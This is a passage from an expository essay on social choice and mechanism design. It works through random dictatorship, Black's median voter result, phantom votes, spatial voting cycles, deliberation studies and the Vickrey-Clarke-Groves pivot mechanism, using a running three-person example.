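Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank A first, voting on a random pair leaves A out one time in three. Suppose we require unanimity, so that an option everyone ranks first is certain to win. With at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules are then *random dictatorships*, in which each person has a fixed probability of being the dictator. Drawing a ballot from a hat gives everyone the same probability.

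A little randomness does not help much either. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proves that a rule with limited randomness that respects unanimity is either manipulable or dictatorial. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends Gibbard's earlier result from ranked ballots to any mechanism with finitely many actions.

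### What random dictatorship costs

In the running example, an equal random dictatorship chooses each option with probability one third. If we take the money values as utilities, the expected utilities are 5 for Ana, about 4.7 for Ben and 4 for Chloe. The expected total is about 13.7, compared with 16 for B and 14 for A.

In its favor, this procedure treats everyone alike and never picks an option that everybody likes less than another. If 60% of a group want one option and 40% want another, the options have a 60% and a 40% chance of being chosen, so a permanent minority sometimes gets its way. However, each draw gives one person their first choice, even if everyone else detests it.

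Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. Suppose the three discover a fourth option, D, worth 8 to Ana, 9 to Ben and 6 to Chloe. Each ranks it second. All three would much rather have D for certain than enter the lottery, but random dictatorship never chooses D because it is nobody's favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a starker example in which 1,000 people all have different favourites but share a second choice, which random dictatorship selects with probability zero.

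Gibbard proved that this defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, a strategy-proof rule on ranked ballots must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery or a certain outcome. So if Ana, Ben and Chloe insist on strategy-proofness, they have to choose between sharing power and being sure of adopting a compromise they all prefer. Gibbard called these mixtures of one-person and two-option rules "grossly defective".

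The difficulty remains even if people report numerical utilities, which, unlike rankings, can show that D is a close second. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that random dictatorships are still the only rules that are both strategy-proof and unanimous when there are at least three options. This is more surprising than Gibbard's result, because changing a reported utility could in principle alter every option's probability.

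Dutta and colleagues later found a simpler proof, whose central step shows why compromises lose to voters' favourites. Suppose only Ana and Ben vote. Ana's favourite is A, Ben's is B, and both report D as a very close second. An earlier step shows that when one person's favourite is the other's very close second, all but a negligible amount of the probability goes to the two favourites, with a fixed share *p* for Ana's and 1 − *p* for Ben's.

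Now imagine that Ana's true favourite is D, that A is a very close second for her, and that B is worth nothing to her. If she is honest, she gets D with probability *p* and B otherwise. If she pretends to prefer A slightly, she gets either A or D with their combined probability under the original reports. To keep her honest, that combined probability must be at most *p*. The same argument for Ben shows that the combined probability of B and D must be at most 1 − *p*. Adding the two conditions gives

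P(A) + P(B) + 2P(D) ≤ 1.

But if A, B and D are the only options, their probabilities cannot add up to less than 1, so D must have probability zero. Giving a compromise any chance of being chosen would tempt people to misstate which option they like best.

The theorem relies on arbitrarily small differences in utility. If people cannot distinguish differences below some minimum size, other strategy-proof rules exist, and Dutta and colleagues construct one. As the minimum shrinks towards zero, though, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches random dictatorship.

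### Asking for a whole ranking

Arrow wanted a collective ranking, which might seem harder to manipulate than a single winner because a lie that improves one part of the ranking may worsen another. Lederer (2026) investigated whether it is harder in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*. Whether a person gains from lying depends on how they compare collective rankings, and Lederer assumed that people prefer the ranking that disagrees with their own about the fewest pairs of options.

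With three options, this does make honesty possible. The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters, added up over every pair of options. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, their three rankings tie, and if they break the tie alphabetically, Ana's ranking wins. It disagrees with Ben's about two pairs. If Ben reports C, B, A, the result becomes C, A, B, which still disagrees with his true ranking about two pairs, so he gains nothing by this measure. He would have gained if he cared only about which option came first, so this finding depends heavily on how we assume people compare rankings.

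The escape can fail with as few as four options. Lederer proved that no strategy-proof rule treats all voters alike and respects every unanimous preference between two options when there are either at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The limits on the number of voters are necessary, because such rules exist for four options with three or five voters. Equal treatment of voters is also necessary, because other researchers have found non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity. In that respect the theorem is weaker than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, which rules out everything except dictatorship.

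A computer did most of the proof. Two voters with five options can produce 14,400 profiles, and the rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. A program turned the requirements into a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that it cannot be satisfied. A similar calculation covered four voters and four options. Lederer extended these cases by adding options at the bottom of every list and replacing each voter with several copies. A human-readable proof of the five-option case runs to more than 20 pages, so the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem.

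Lederer also calculated how much a voter can gain by lying. The gain is the number of pairs of options on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking when the voter lies, divided by the number when the voter is honest. Under the Borda count this ratio has no upper limit, because a voter whose honest ballot leads to agreement on no pairs may get some by lying. Under the Kemeny rule with five options, the largest possible ratio is between 5 and 10. It falls to 3 under a rule that orders options by the worst place any voter gives them. These worst cases do not show how much a typical voter could gain.

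### What the theorem assumes

Gibbard's theorem does not assume that people submit only rankings, so collecting more information is not enough to escape it. Narahari (2012), in *The Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem and Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, goes through the assumptions of the version for social choice functions and the way out that each one leaves. Together with the exclusion of chance, they are:

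- **At least three outcomes are possible.** Two-way majority votes are strategy-proof, but a series of them need not be, as Ana showed by voting for B in the first round.
- **People may have any preferences over the outcomes.** The proof needs all six profiles in the table. If some of them could never occur, because the options lie on a common line or because people care about money in a predictable way, a good strategy-proof rule may exist.
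- **Each person's best action must not depend on what the others do.** A designer could instead ask only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest, or accept a rule under which lying seldom pays.
- **Chance plays no part.** Allowing it while keeping strategy-proofness, unanimity and unrestricted preferences leads only to random dictatorship.

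## The view that real disagreements have enough structure

Both theorems assume that people might hold any ranking. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the more a group knows about its members' preferences in advance, the fewer profiles its procedure has to handle. If some profiles never occur, a rule's failure on them does no harm. The economist Duncan Black argued in 1948 that many real disagreements have this kind of structure, because they concern how much of one thing to have, or how far to the left or right to go.

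### Black's median result

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own ten hectares and must decide how many to plant with trees. Ana would like 2, Ben 5 and Chloe 9. On either side of their favourite, each likes an amount less the further away it is. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Ben must prefer 4 to 3 and 6 to 7, but he can rank amounts on opposite sides of 5, such as 4 and 7, either way.

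Five hectares, the median favourite, beats every other amount in a majority vote. Against anything smaller, Ben and Chloe both vote for 5, because the smaller amount lies further from their favourites in the same direction. Against anything larger, Ana and Ben do. The argument works for any odd number of people, since those whose favourite is at or above the median always form a majority, and so do those at or below it. (With an even number there can be two medians, and Black gave one person the power to break the tie.)

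Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. If nobody is indifferent between two options, preferences that are single-peaked over the whole line are also single-peaked over any three options on it. By the median result, one of the three beats the other two, so they cannot form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. Majority voting therefore gives a complete ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

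The original disagreement about A, B and C cannot arise if the options lie on a line and everyone has single-peaked preferences. One option would have to be in the middle, and nobody would rank it last, because one of the end options is always worse. But Ben ranks A last, Chloe B and Ana C, so none of the three can be in the middle. Profiles 3 and 4 in Reny's proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem have the same feature, so the proof does not work when preferences are single-peaked.

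### Phantom votes

The group could instead plant the average of the three favourites, 5.33 hectares. Chloe could then raise the result to 5.67 by asking for 10. Under the median rule, asking for 10 changes nothing, and she can move the result only by asking for less than 5, which moves it further from her favourite.

Moulin (*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, 1980) found all the rules that share this property, and Weymark (*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, 2011) states the theorem precisely. Suppose n people have single-peaked preferences and a rule uses only their reported favourites. The rule is strategy-proof and treats everyone alike if and only if its outcome is always the median of the n reports and some n + 1 fixed numbers. Economists call the fixed numbers *phantom votes* because they act like ballots from people who do not exist.

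The phantoms can be derived by fixing Ana's and Chloe's reports and considering which outcomes Ben can produce by varying his. These outcomes must form an unbroken range. If he could get 3 or 7 but nothing in between, and his favourite was 5, the right choice would depend on whether he preferred 3 to 7, which cannot be determined from his favourite alone. Given an unbroken range, honesty is always best for Ben only if he gets the point in it closest to his favourite. That point is the median of his favourite and the two ends of the range. Repeating the argument for each person gives Moulin's formula.

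With three people there are four phantoms, placed at the amounts the group would plant if nobody, one person, two people or everybody asked for 10 hectares and the rest asked for 0. For the rule to be efficient as well, meaning that no other amount would be better for everyone, the first phantom must be at 0 and the last at 10. These two cancel out, which leaves two phantoms to place freely, or n − 1 in a group of n people.

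Suppose the group puts its two free phantoms at 6 and 7, which favours planting more trees. The five numbers are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so the group plants 6 hectares. Ben wants 5, so he might exaggerate and ask for 0. The numbers become 0, 2, 6, 7 and 9, and the median is still 6. If he asks for 6.5 instead, the result rises to 6.5, which is worse for him. With both phantoms at 0, the result would always be the smallest request. With both at 4, the group would plant 4 hectares unless all three people wanted more than that or all three wanted less.

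Weymark also shows that every efficient strategy-proof rule for these preferences uses only people's favourites, so little is lost by considering only such rules. Dropping the requirement of equal treatment allows more rules, including dictatorship. None of them takes account of how much people care, so the median stays the same even if Chloe would pay a large sum for each extra hectare.

The result depends on the shape of the preferences. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, extends it to groups that choose an interval, such as the opening hours of a hall. Suppose Ana wants 8:00 to 18:00, Ben 10:00 to 12:00 and Chloe 14:00 to 20:00. The median start and the median end give 10:00 to 18:00. Yu proves that, with an odd number of people, this is the only efficient, strategy-proof rule that treats everyone the same, so the designer can no longer choose where to place phantoms.

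No such rule exists for an even number of people. If Ana wants 8:00 to 20:00 and Ben wants 13:00 to 15:00, taking the earlier start and the earlier end gives 8:00 to 15:00. But both might rather have 13:00 to 20:00 if Ana cares mostly about the end and Ben mostly about the start. Taking the later start and the later end fails in the same way if their priorities are reversed.

Sometimes each person has a least favourite point on a line and prefers options farther from it, as when every household along a road wants the rubbish dump as far from its own door as possible. Majority preferences still do not cycle, but *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) restates the known result that every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must place the dump at one of the two ends of the road.

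### A second dimension

Now suppose the three must decide where to dig a well. Ben's house is 60 metres east of Ana's, and Chloe's is 60 metres north of Ana's. Each wants the well as close to home as possible. The current plan puts it inside the triangle formed by their houses, and somebody proposes a series of new sites.

| Vote | Site, measured from Ana's house | Metres from Ana | From Ben | From Chloe | In favour |
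|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 east, 20 north | 28 | 45 | 45 | |
| 1 | 39 east, 39 north | 55 | 44 | 44 | Ben, Chloe |
| 2 | 39 east, 38 south | 54 | 43 | 105 | Ana, Ben |
| 3 | 96 east, 19 north | 98 | 41 | 104 | Ben, Chloe |
| 4 | 94 west, 19 north | 96 | 155 | 103 | Ana, Chloe |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and after four votes the well is more than twice as far from everybody as it was at the start. Each proposal moves the well across the straight line through two of the houses, almost to its mirror image on the other side. The exact mirror image would be as far from each house as the old site is, so a point just short of it is slightly closer to both.

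Every site can be beaten in this way. A site off the line through two of the houses loses to one closer to that line, so an unbeatable site would have to lie on all three lines at once, and the three lines that form a triangle have no common point. Charles Plott established the general condition in 1967. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives a version for an odd number of voters who judge options by their distance from a favourite point. A *median line* is one with no more than half of the favourite points on either side. An option is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. For three voters, this requires the houses to stand in a row, which is Black's case again. With more voters, the favourite points must balance around the winner in every direction, and even a tiny move can upset the balance.

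McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that once this balance fails, cycles generally spread to the whole space. For almost any two points, some series of majority votes leads from the first to the second, even if everyone prefers the first. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) report in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some of their colleagues thought such results ruled out a science of politics.

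I think that reaction was excessive. In the well example, whoever sets the agenda has to know exactly where everyone lives. The voters have to turn out for gains of one or two metres, without noticing where the series is going, while the site jumps up to 190 metres across the field. Feld and colleagues add that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the final vote. Under that rule the last site would face the first one and lose by three votes to none. They also show that moving outcomes towards the centre is much easier than moving them away from it. They measure the agenda-setter's freedom by the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The smaller the yolk, the longer and wilder the series of proposals needed to move the result outwards. For the three houses, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with a radius of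 about 18 metres.

A group can also require more than a bare majority to defeat an option. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which the average voter's favourite option cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Or the group can choose several options at once, as when drawing up a shortlist. Without any structure, a single winner can be very unpopular. In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) give an example with six voters and six candidates in which, whoever wins, five of the six voters prefer the same other candidate. They also cite a 2026 proof that there is always some set of five options such that no majority prefers any one outside option to all five. Nobody knows yet whether three or four options would be enough.

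Voting in two dimensions remains strategy-proof if the group votes on each dimension separately, but the result depends on which axes the group uses. If Ana, Ben and Chloe take the median of their positions from west to east and then from south to north, the well goes at Ana's front door. If they use diagonal axes, from south-west to north-east and from north-west to south-east, it goes halfway between Ben and Chloe. Efficiency becomes harder to keep as dimensions are added. Yu reports that Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed in 2007 that with more than two dimensions, rules that are both efficient and strategy-proof are almost dictatorial in a wide class of such problems.

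### How often majorities cycle

If every ranking of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three voters, and it rises towards 8.8% as the electorate grows. The second figure comes from treating the majority margins of A over B, B over C and C over A as normally distributed. Any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, and a cycle occurs when all three have the same sign, which has probability

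1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

With five options, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 25%.

These figures describe a population with no collective preference. Every contest is nearly a tie, so chance decides the direction of each majority. If voters lean even slightly towards one ranking, the majorities in a large enough electorate will almost certainly match it. Random rankings are therefore a poor guide to elections, although they may be a fair guide to small committees.

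Cycles do occur in real elections, but less often than the theory of random rankings would suggest for large fields of candidates. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 literature review found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. Ranked ballots allow a more systematic check, since they show how each pair of candidates would have fared against each other. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined more than 180 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2022 and found one in which no candidate would have beaten every other head to head, a 2021 race for a seat on the Minneapolis city council.

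This evidence weakens Riker's argument, which depended on failures being frequent or undetectable. Ingham (2013) describes denying that they are frequent as the main reply to Riker, and credits Gerry Mackie with the most detailed version of that reply. The evidence does not settle the matter for legislatures. In elections, parties have already narrowed the field by the time voters see a ballot. But a bill can combine many issues, and a parliament seldom votes on every pair of possible versions, so a cycle there could easily go unnoticed.

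### Does discussion help?

Another reply to Riker is that discussion creates the structure Black needed. People who talk about energy, for example, may come to see coal, gas and wind as ordered from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. They can agree on that order while disagreeing about which option is best. The philosopher Christian List calls agreement on the order *meta-agreement*.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each, researchers interviewed a random sample of the public and sent them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spent a weekend in randomly assigned small groups, questioned experts and answered the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each.

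The outcome measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit on one line, whichever line that was. Ana, Ben and Chloe would score two-thirds for their rankings of A, B and C, because any two of those rankings fit on one line but all three do not.

| Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that had received little public attention (electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing in New Haven) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
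| Three in between (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Three that people had already argued about (New Haven's airport, the Australian head of state, the British monarchy) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The average rise was 0.147 among participants who had learned the most, as judged by factual questions at the end, and 0.052 among the rest. Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer. In New Haven, half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Most or all of the movement on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when a group was discussing it, so the briefing papers alone probably did not cause it.

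The study is less conclusive about cycles than about structure. All thirteen issues had a majority winner before anyone deliberated, even those where fewer than a quarter of the participants fitted on one line. The study therefore could not test whether discussion produces a majority winner where there was none, though discussion did change which option won on eight issues. The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the thirteen issues come from polls that Texas electricity companies commissioned. The best-fitting line often changed over the weekend, which makes the before and after scores harder to compare.

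Riker conceded in 1982 that discussion could produce a common dimension, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without having had much attention. That seems right, but the disputes that trouble a democracy most are often those people have already argued about for years, and the average did not rise on those disputes.

### Amounts and values

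The polls give some support to the idea that the median works for disputes about amounts and fails for disputes about values. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing. The goals for electricity supply, which included low cost, a clean environment and new jobs, had the lowest scores.

But two of the three lists of goals had five options, and longer lists produce lower scores. List and colleagues suggest a correction, which expresses a score's distance above its theoretical minimum as a share of the largest possible distance. In the three Texas polls that asked about both goals and policies, the corrected scores before deliberation are 0.14 for goals and 0.08 for policies, and both are 0.29 afterwards. By this measure, people's rankings of broad goals were at least as orderly as their rankings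 of policies.

The number of considerations, and whether the compromises between them are any good, seem to matter more. If people care only about cost and cleanliness, the options may well form a line. If they also care about jobs, the options spread out over a plane, where the mirror trick works. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the options are amounts of a single thing. Suppose a town must choose high, medium or low spending on its school. One parent wants an excellent school and will otherwise go private, so ranks the options high, low, medium. A second voter ranks them low, medium, high, and a third ranks them medium, high, low. A majority then prefers low to medium, another prefers medium to high, and another prefers high to low.

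## The view that people should pay for the effect of their votes

Single-peaked preferences make majority voting work by limiting how people can disagree, and money limits disagreement in another way. Ana, Ben and Chloe may rank A, B and C in any order, but each would rather keep a unit of money than lose it. If their preferences are quasi-linear, the value each person places on that unit also doesn't depend on what the group decides. Three economists independently found that, under these conditions, a group can choose the option with the highest total value while ensuring that no one does better by lying.

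The first was William Vickrey, who in 1961 analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. The winner would also have paid 8 after bidding 9 or 12, so bidders have no reason to bid anything but their true value. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, extended the idea to goods that everybody shares. Tideman (2013), in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process*, recalls that Gordon Tullock accepted Clarke's paper for publication without understanding it, because it would be important if it was right. Theodore Groves published a more general version in 1973. Economists call the family *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms*, and the version suited to voting is the pivot mechanism.

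### A price for each option

The pivot mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total and charges each person the loss that their report causes the others. Ben and Chloe together value A at 5, B at 10 and C at 11, so C would win without Ana. Her report changes the decision to B, which is worth 1 less to them, so she pays 1. Without Ben, A would win with a total of 14. B is worth 6 to Ana and Chloe, so Ben pays the difference of 8. B would still win without Chloe, so she pays nothing.

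In effect, each person faces a price list. Ana can have A for 6, B for 1, or C for nothing, since the others would choose C anyway. She cannot change these prices, because they depend only on what Ben and Chloe report.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Net gain from A | Net gain from B | Net gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
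| Chloe | 7 | 0 | 12 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

At these prices, all three do best with B, although only Ben ranks it first. Clarke noticed the same agreement in his version, where people choose a quantity of a public good.

A false report can only make someone buy a different option at the listed price. If Ana overstates the value of A as 20, its total rises to 25 and it wins. She then pays 6 for something worth 9 to her, gaining 3 instead of the 5 she would have gained by reporting honestly. If Chloe repeats her earlier lie and reports 8 for A instead of 5, she now gets A at a price of 7, which leaves her 2 worse off.

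### Why honesty is always best

Let x* be the option with the highest reported total, and let v_j(x) be the value that person j reports for option x. Person i pays

p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had in total without i, and the second is what they get from the option chosen. Ana's net gain is therefore her true value for x*, plus the others' reported value for x*, minus the most they could have had without her. She can't affect the last amount. The other two add up to the group's total value for x*, so she wants the group to choose the option that makes this sum largest. If she reports her value honestly, the mechanism chooses that option, so she can't gain by lying. This is true even if Ben and Chloe lie.

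Groves saw that the last term could be any amount that does not depend on the person's own report. For example, a mechanism could pay everyone a fixed sum for taking part without affecting their incentives. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, cite their earlier proof that any strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the option with the highest total must use Groves's payment formula.

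### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

An outcome of the pivot mechanism is an option and three payments. Gibbard's theorem does not apply, because quasi-linear preferences limit how people can rank such outcomes. Once we know what A, B and C are worth to Ben, we know how he ranks every combination of an option and a payment. With rankings limited in this way, a mechanism can be strategy-proof without having a dictator.

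The mechanism also falls outside Arrow's theorem, because it uses more information than rankings, and money totals cannot form a cycle unless wealth affects what people will pay. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock 1976) gives an example in which a voter would pay 22 for B over C and 32 for A over B. After paying 22 to get B, the voter is poorer and might add only 28 to get A, and so would pay 50 for A over C rather than 54. A second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay 31 for B over A, 21 for C over B and 51 for C over A. If the group compares the options in pairs, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1.

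Tideman and Tullock would make each voter place all the options on one scale, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did, and accept the resulting inaccuracy. The mechanism's guarantee of honesty is then only approximate when the sums are large enough to affect people's wealth.

### What else money can achieve

A group might not want to choose the highest total. It might want to give poorer members more weight, or to protect the status quo. Kevin Roberts worked out in 1979 which rules payments can make strategy-proof. Suppose that preferences are quasi-linear, that people's values for the options can be any numbers, that at least three options can win and that chance plays no part. Then the rule must choose the option x with the highest score

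Σ_i w_i v_i(x) + c(x),

where w_i is a fixed weight for each person and c(x) is a fixed bonus for each option. The weights cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. Economists call such rules *affine maximizers*. With equal weights and no bonuses, the result is the original rule.

In the running example, a bonus of 3 for A would make it win by 17 to 16. A would also win if Ben's reports counted for half. The charges have to change along with the weights. If Ben exaggerated enough to make B win, Ana and Chloe would lose a total of 8, and he would have to pay twice that, or 16, because his reports count for half. B is worth only 10 to him, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

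The first step in Roberts' proof resembles monotonicity in the proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If A wins, and everyone's value for A then rises relative to every other option, A must still win. Marchant and Mishra call this condition "positive association of differences". It holds because Ana faces a fixed price for each option when the other reports are fixed. If A already gave her the most value after subtracting its price, its advantage over the other options has now grown. The same argument applies to each person in turn. Roberts showed that with three or more options and unrestricted values, only affine maximizers satisfy the condition.

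This excludes many attractive rules. No system of charges can make the Borda count strategy-proof on this domain, because the Borda count ignores the size of people's values yet gives several people influence. Nor can charges support a rule that compares options by the value each has to the person who values it least, and picks the option for which that value is highest. Marchant and Mishra point out that the restriction is looser when there are only two options. Majority voting is then strategy-proof without any payments, even though it is not an affine maximizer.

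If one person has all the weight and there are no bonuses, that person is a dictator of the kind that Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite found. Dictatorship was the only possibility without money, but payments make it one extreme of a range that also includes equal weights. Somebody still has to choose a point in that range, and Roberts' theorem does not determine which one is right. The pivot mechanism therefore avoids the incentive problem but leaves open Arrow's older question of how to compare people.

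The theorem does not depend entirely on quasi-linear preferences. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) proves a version for a wider class of preferences, in which the only possible rules are affine maximizers of willingness to pay, provided that the mechanism never pays participants and never leaves them worse off for taking part. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, extends the result to another class and regards this more as a fuller statement of the original theorem than as a new domain.

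### The money left over

B is the best option, worth 16 units to Ana, Ben and Chloe together, but they pay 9 under a mechanism designed to get them to reveal their preferences. If that money leaves the group, they keep only 7, less than half of B's value. They would have had 14 by agreeing on A, and an expected 13.7 by choosing one person's favourite at random.

Sharing the 9 units equally would remedy this, but it would also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Chloe could report 6 for A instead of 5. B would still win and she would still pay nothing, but Ben's charge would rise from 8 to 9, increasing her share of the refund by a third of a unit.

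Hurwicz, Walker, and Green and Laffont each proved in the mid-1970s that no other refund can solve the problem completely. Mansour, Agron and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanism Design and Social Choice*, give a two-person argument that is easy to adapt. Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to build a shed and split its cost of 6 equally. Someone who values the shed at 4 would gain 1 from building it, and someone who values it at nothing would lose 3, so they should build it only if both want it.

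Under Groves' formula, the mechanism must pay each person the other's reported net gain, plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. Ana's amount is a₁ if Ben wants the shed and a₀ if he does not. Ben's is b₁ if Ana wants the shed and b₀ if she does not.

| Who wants the shed? | Decision | Total paid to Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Build | a₁ + b₁ + 2 |
| Neither | Do not build | a₀ + b₀ |
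| Only Ana | Do not build | a₀ + b₁ |
| Only Ben | Do not build | a₁ + b₀ |

A balanced budget requires every total to be zero. But the first two add up to 2 more than the last two, whatever amounts we choose, so at least one must differ from zero. If the mechanism never runs a deficit, Ana and Ben must sometimes pay at least 1 between them for a shed that they do not build. (A balanced budget is possible if honesty only has to be best on average when everyone else is honest.)

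Partial rebates are still possible. One method gives each person a third of what the mechanism would have collected if only the other two had voted. Nobody can affect their own rebate, so it gives no one a reason to lie. In the running example, Ana gets 2, Ben 0.67 and Chloe 1, which reduces the loss from 9 to 5.33. But the rebates can exceed the charges collected. If Ana valued C at 20 and the other options at nothing, nobody would owe a charge, yet the group would owe Ana and Chloe 2 each. The group would then need an outside fund or smaller rebates.

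Clarke suggested estimating the surplus before anyone reports and handing out that amount in advance. Tideman and Tullock suggested giving the surplus to people who did not vote, or having two communities exchange their surpluses. They also thought splitting the surplus equally would cause very little distortion with more than about a hundred voters, because one person's report would then rarely change anybody's charge.

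The surplus shrinks as the group grows, at least for decisions about how much of something to buy. In Clarke's version, the government assigns each person a share of the cost, and people then report how much they would pay for each further unit. If eleven people each have a share that differs by 10% from what the last unit is worth to them, the surplus is about 0.05% of the cost. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all Americans voted on the federal budget this way, the charges would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny each. Losses like the 9 units out of 16 are therefore a much bigger problem for small groups choosing among a few distinct options than for a nation deciding how much to spend.

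### Collusion

Strategy-proofness prevents a voter from gaining by lying alone, but voters can still gain by lying together. Suppose Ana and Chloe agree to report 30 each for A and to report the other options honestly. A wins with 60 and would still win if either one's report were removed, so neither pays anything. Ana's gain rises from 5 to 9 and Chloe's from 0 to 5, while Ben loses the 2 he would have gained from B.

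Once they have agreed, neither can do better by reporting honestly instead. But each depends on the other to keep the agreement. If Chloe reported honestly, she would lose nothing, but Ana would pay 6. If Ana reported honestly, Chloe would pay 7 for an option worth 5 to her. They also need a good idea of what Ben will report. Green and Laffont illustrate the risk with two people who would each gain 1 from a project and a third who would lose 3. If both supporters report gains of 3, the project goes ahead and they pay nothing. But if the opponent's loss turns out to be 5, each supporter pays 2 for a gain of 1.

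Green and Laffont proved that no choice of payments can make a strategy-proof mechanism resist coalitions if it always chooses the option with the highest total value, even if only coalitions of one particular size can form. A designer who knows who is working together can treat each coalition as a single participant, but coalitions have a strong incentive to hide that they are cooperating.

They also found that if the other people's values follow a normal distribution, a coalition's expected gain from lying falls as the population grows. The chance that any coalition smaller than the square root of the population could gain more than a given amount per member approaches zero. For an electorate of a million, however, the square root is only a thousand. Political parties, unions and churches are far larger and already tell people how to vote, so this result is little reassurance for national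 politics.

One person with two identities can do the same as two colluding people. If Ana registered an imaginary neighbour and reported 30 for A under both names, A would win and she would pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a similar trick in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, using an auction of two radio licences. One firm wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it, while two others would each pay $500 million for a single licence. These two lose if they bid honestly, but if each bids $2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing. A single firm could do the same by bidding under two names.

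### Why governments rarely use it

In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) wrote that he knew of no business that had used the mechanism in its general form. Facebook has since used it to sell advertising. Unlike a group that votes on its own affairs, a seller can keep the charges as revenue, so it does not have the budget problem.

Public decisions raise further difficulties. One is that a voter in a large electorate almost never changes the result, so they pay almost nothing but also have little to gain by working out what each option is worth to them. Tideman and Tullock accepted this weak incentive as a problem for all voting, and were unsure whether it was worse here, where voters have to name sums of money instead of saying yes or no. Clarke expected people with unusual tastes to form groups that would estimate their members' values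 for them. These groups might save voters effort, but they would also be ready-made coalitions.

Another difficulty is that the losers get no compensation. Chloe is no worse off than if she had abstained, but she may be much worse off than before the vote. In Tideman and Tullock's example, a town could pull down someone's house to make a park if the neighbours reported a larger gain than the owner's loss. The mechanism cannot compensate people according to their reported losses, because they would then exaggerate them. Tideman and Tullock would rely on constitutional limits similar to those majority rule needs, such as allowing the proposal only if it includes reasonable compensation.

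The guarantee of honesty also covers only one decision at a time. Rothkopf describes a builder who needs a ton of sand by Wednesday and can bid for it on Monday or Tuesday. The best Monday bid depends on how much competition the builder expects on Tuesday, so there is no longer a bid that is best whatever others do. A town that votes every year has the same problem if one year's reports affect the next year's taxes. Tideman and Tullock therefore insisted that officials never use a person's past reports to set their share of the cost.

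People may also be unable to pay what an option is worth to them. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. For public decisions, this difficulty is part of the broader objection that rich people can afford to report larger values, and that money may be a poor measure of how much something matters.

Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the mechanism in groups of 10 to 60 people. It took some time but was not otherwise hard to use. The result differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions, and those reversals produced an improvement equal to 2.25% of the net benefit of choosing efficiently. Many participants liked being able to express how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. A government would understandably hesitate to override that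 resistance for so small a gain.

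## The view that honesty need only be an equilibrium

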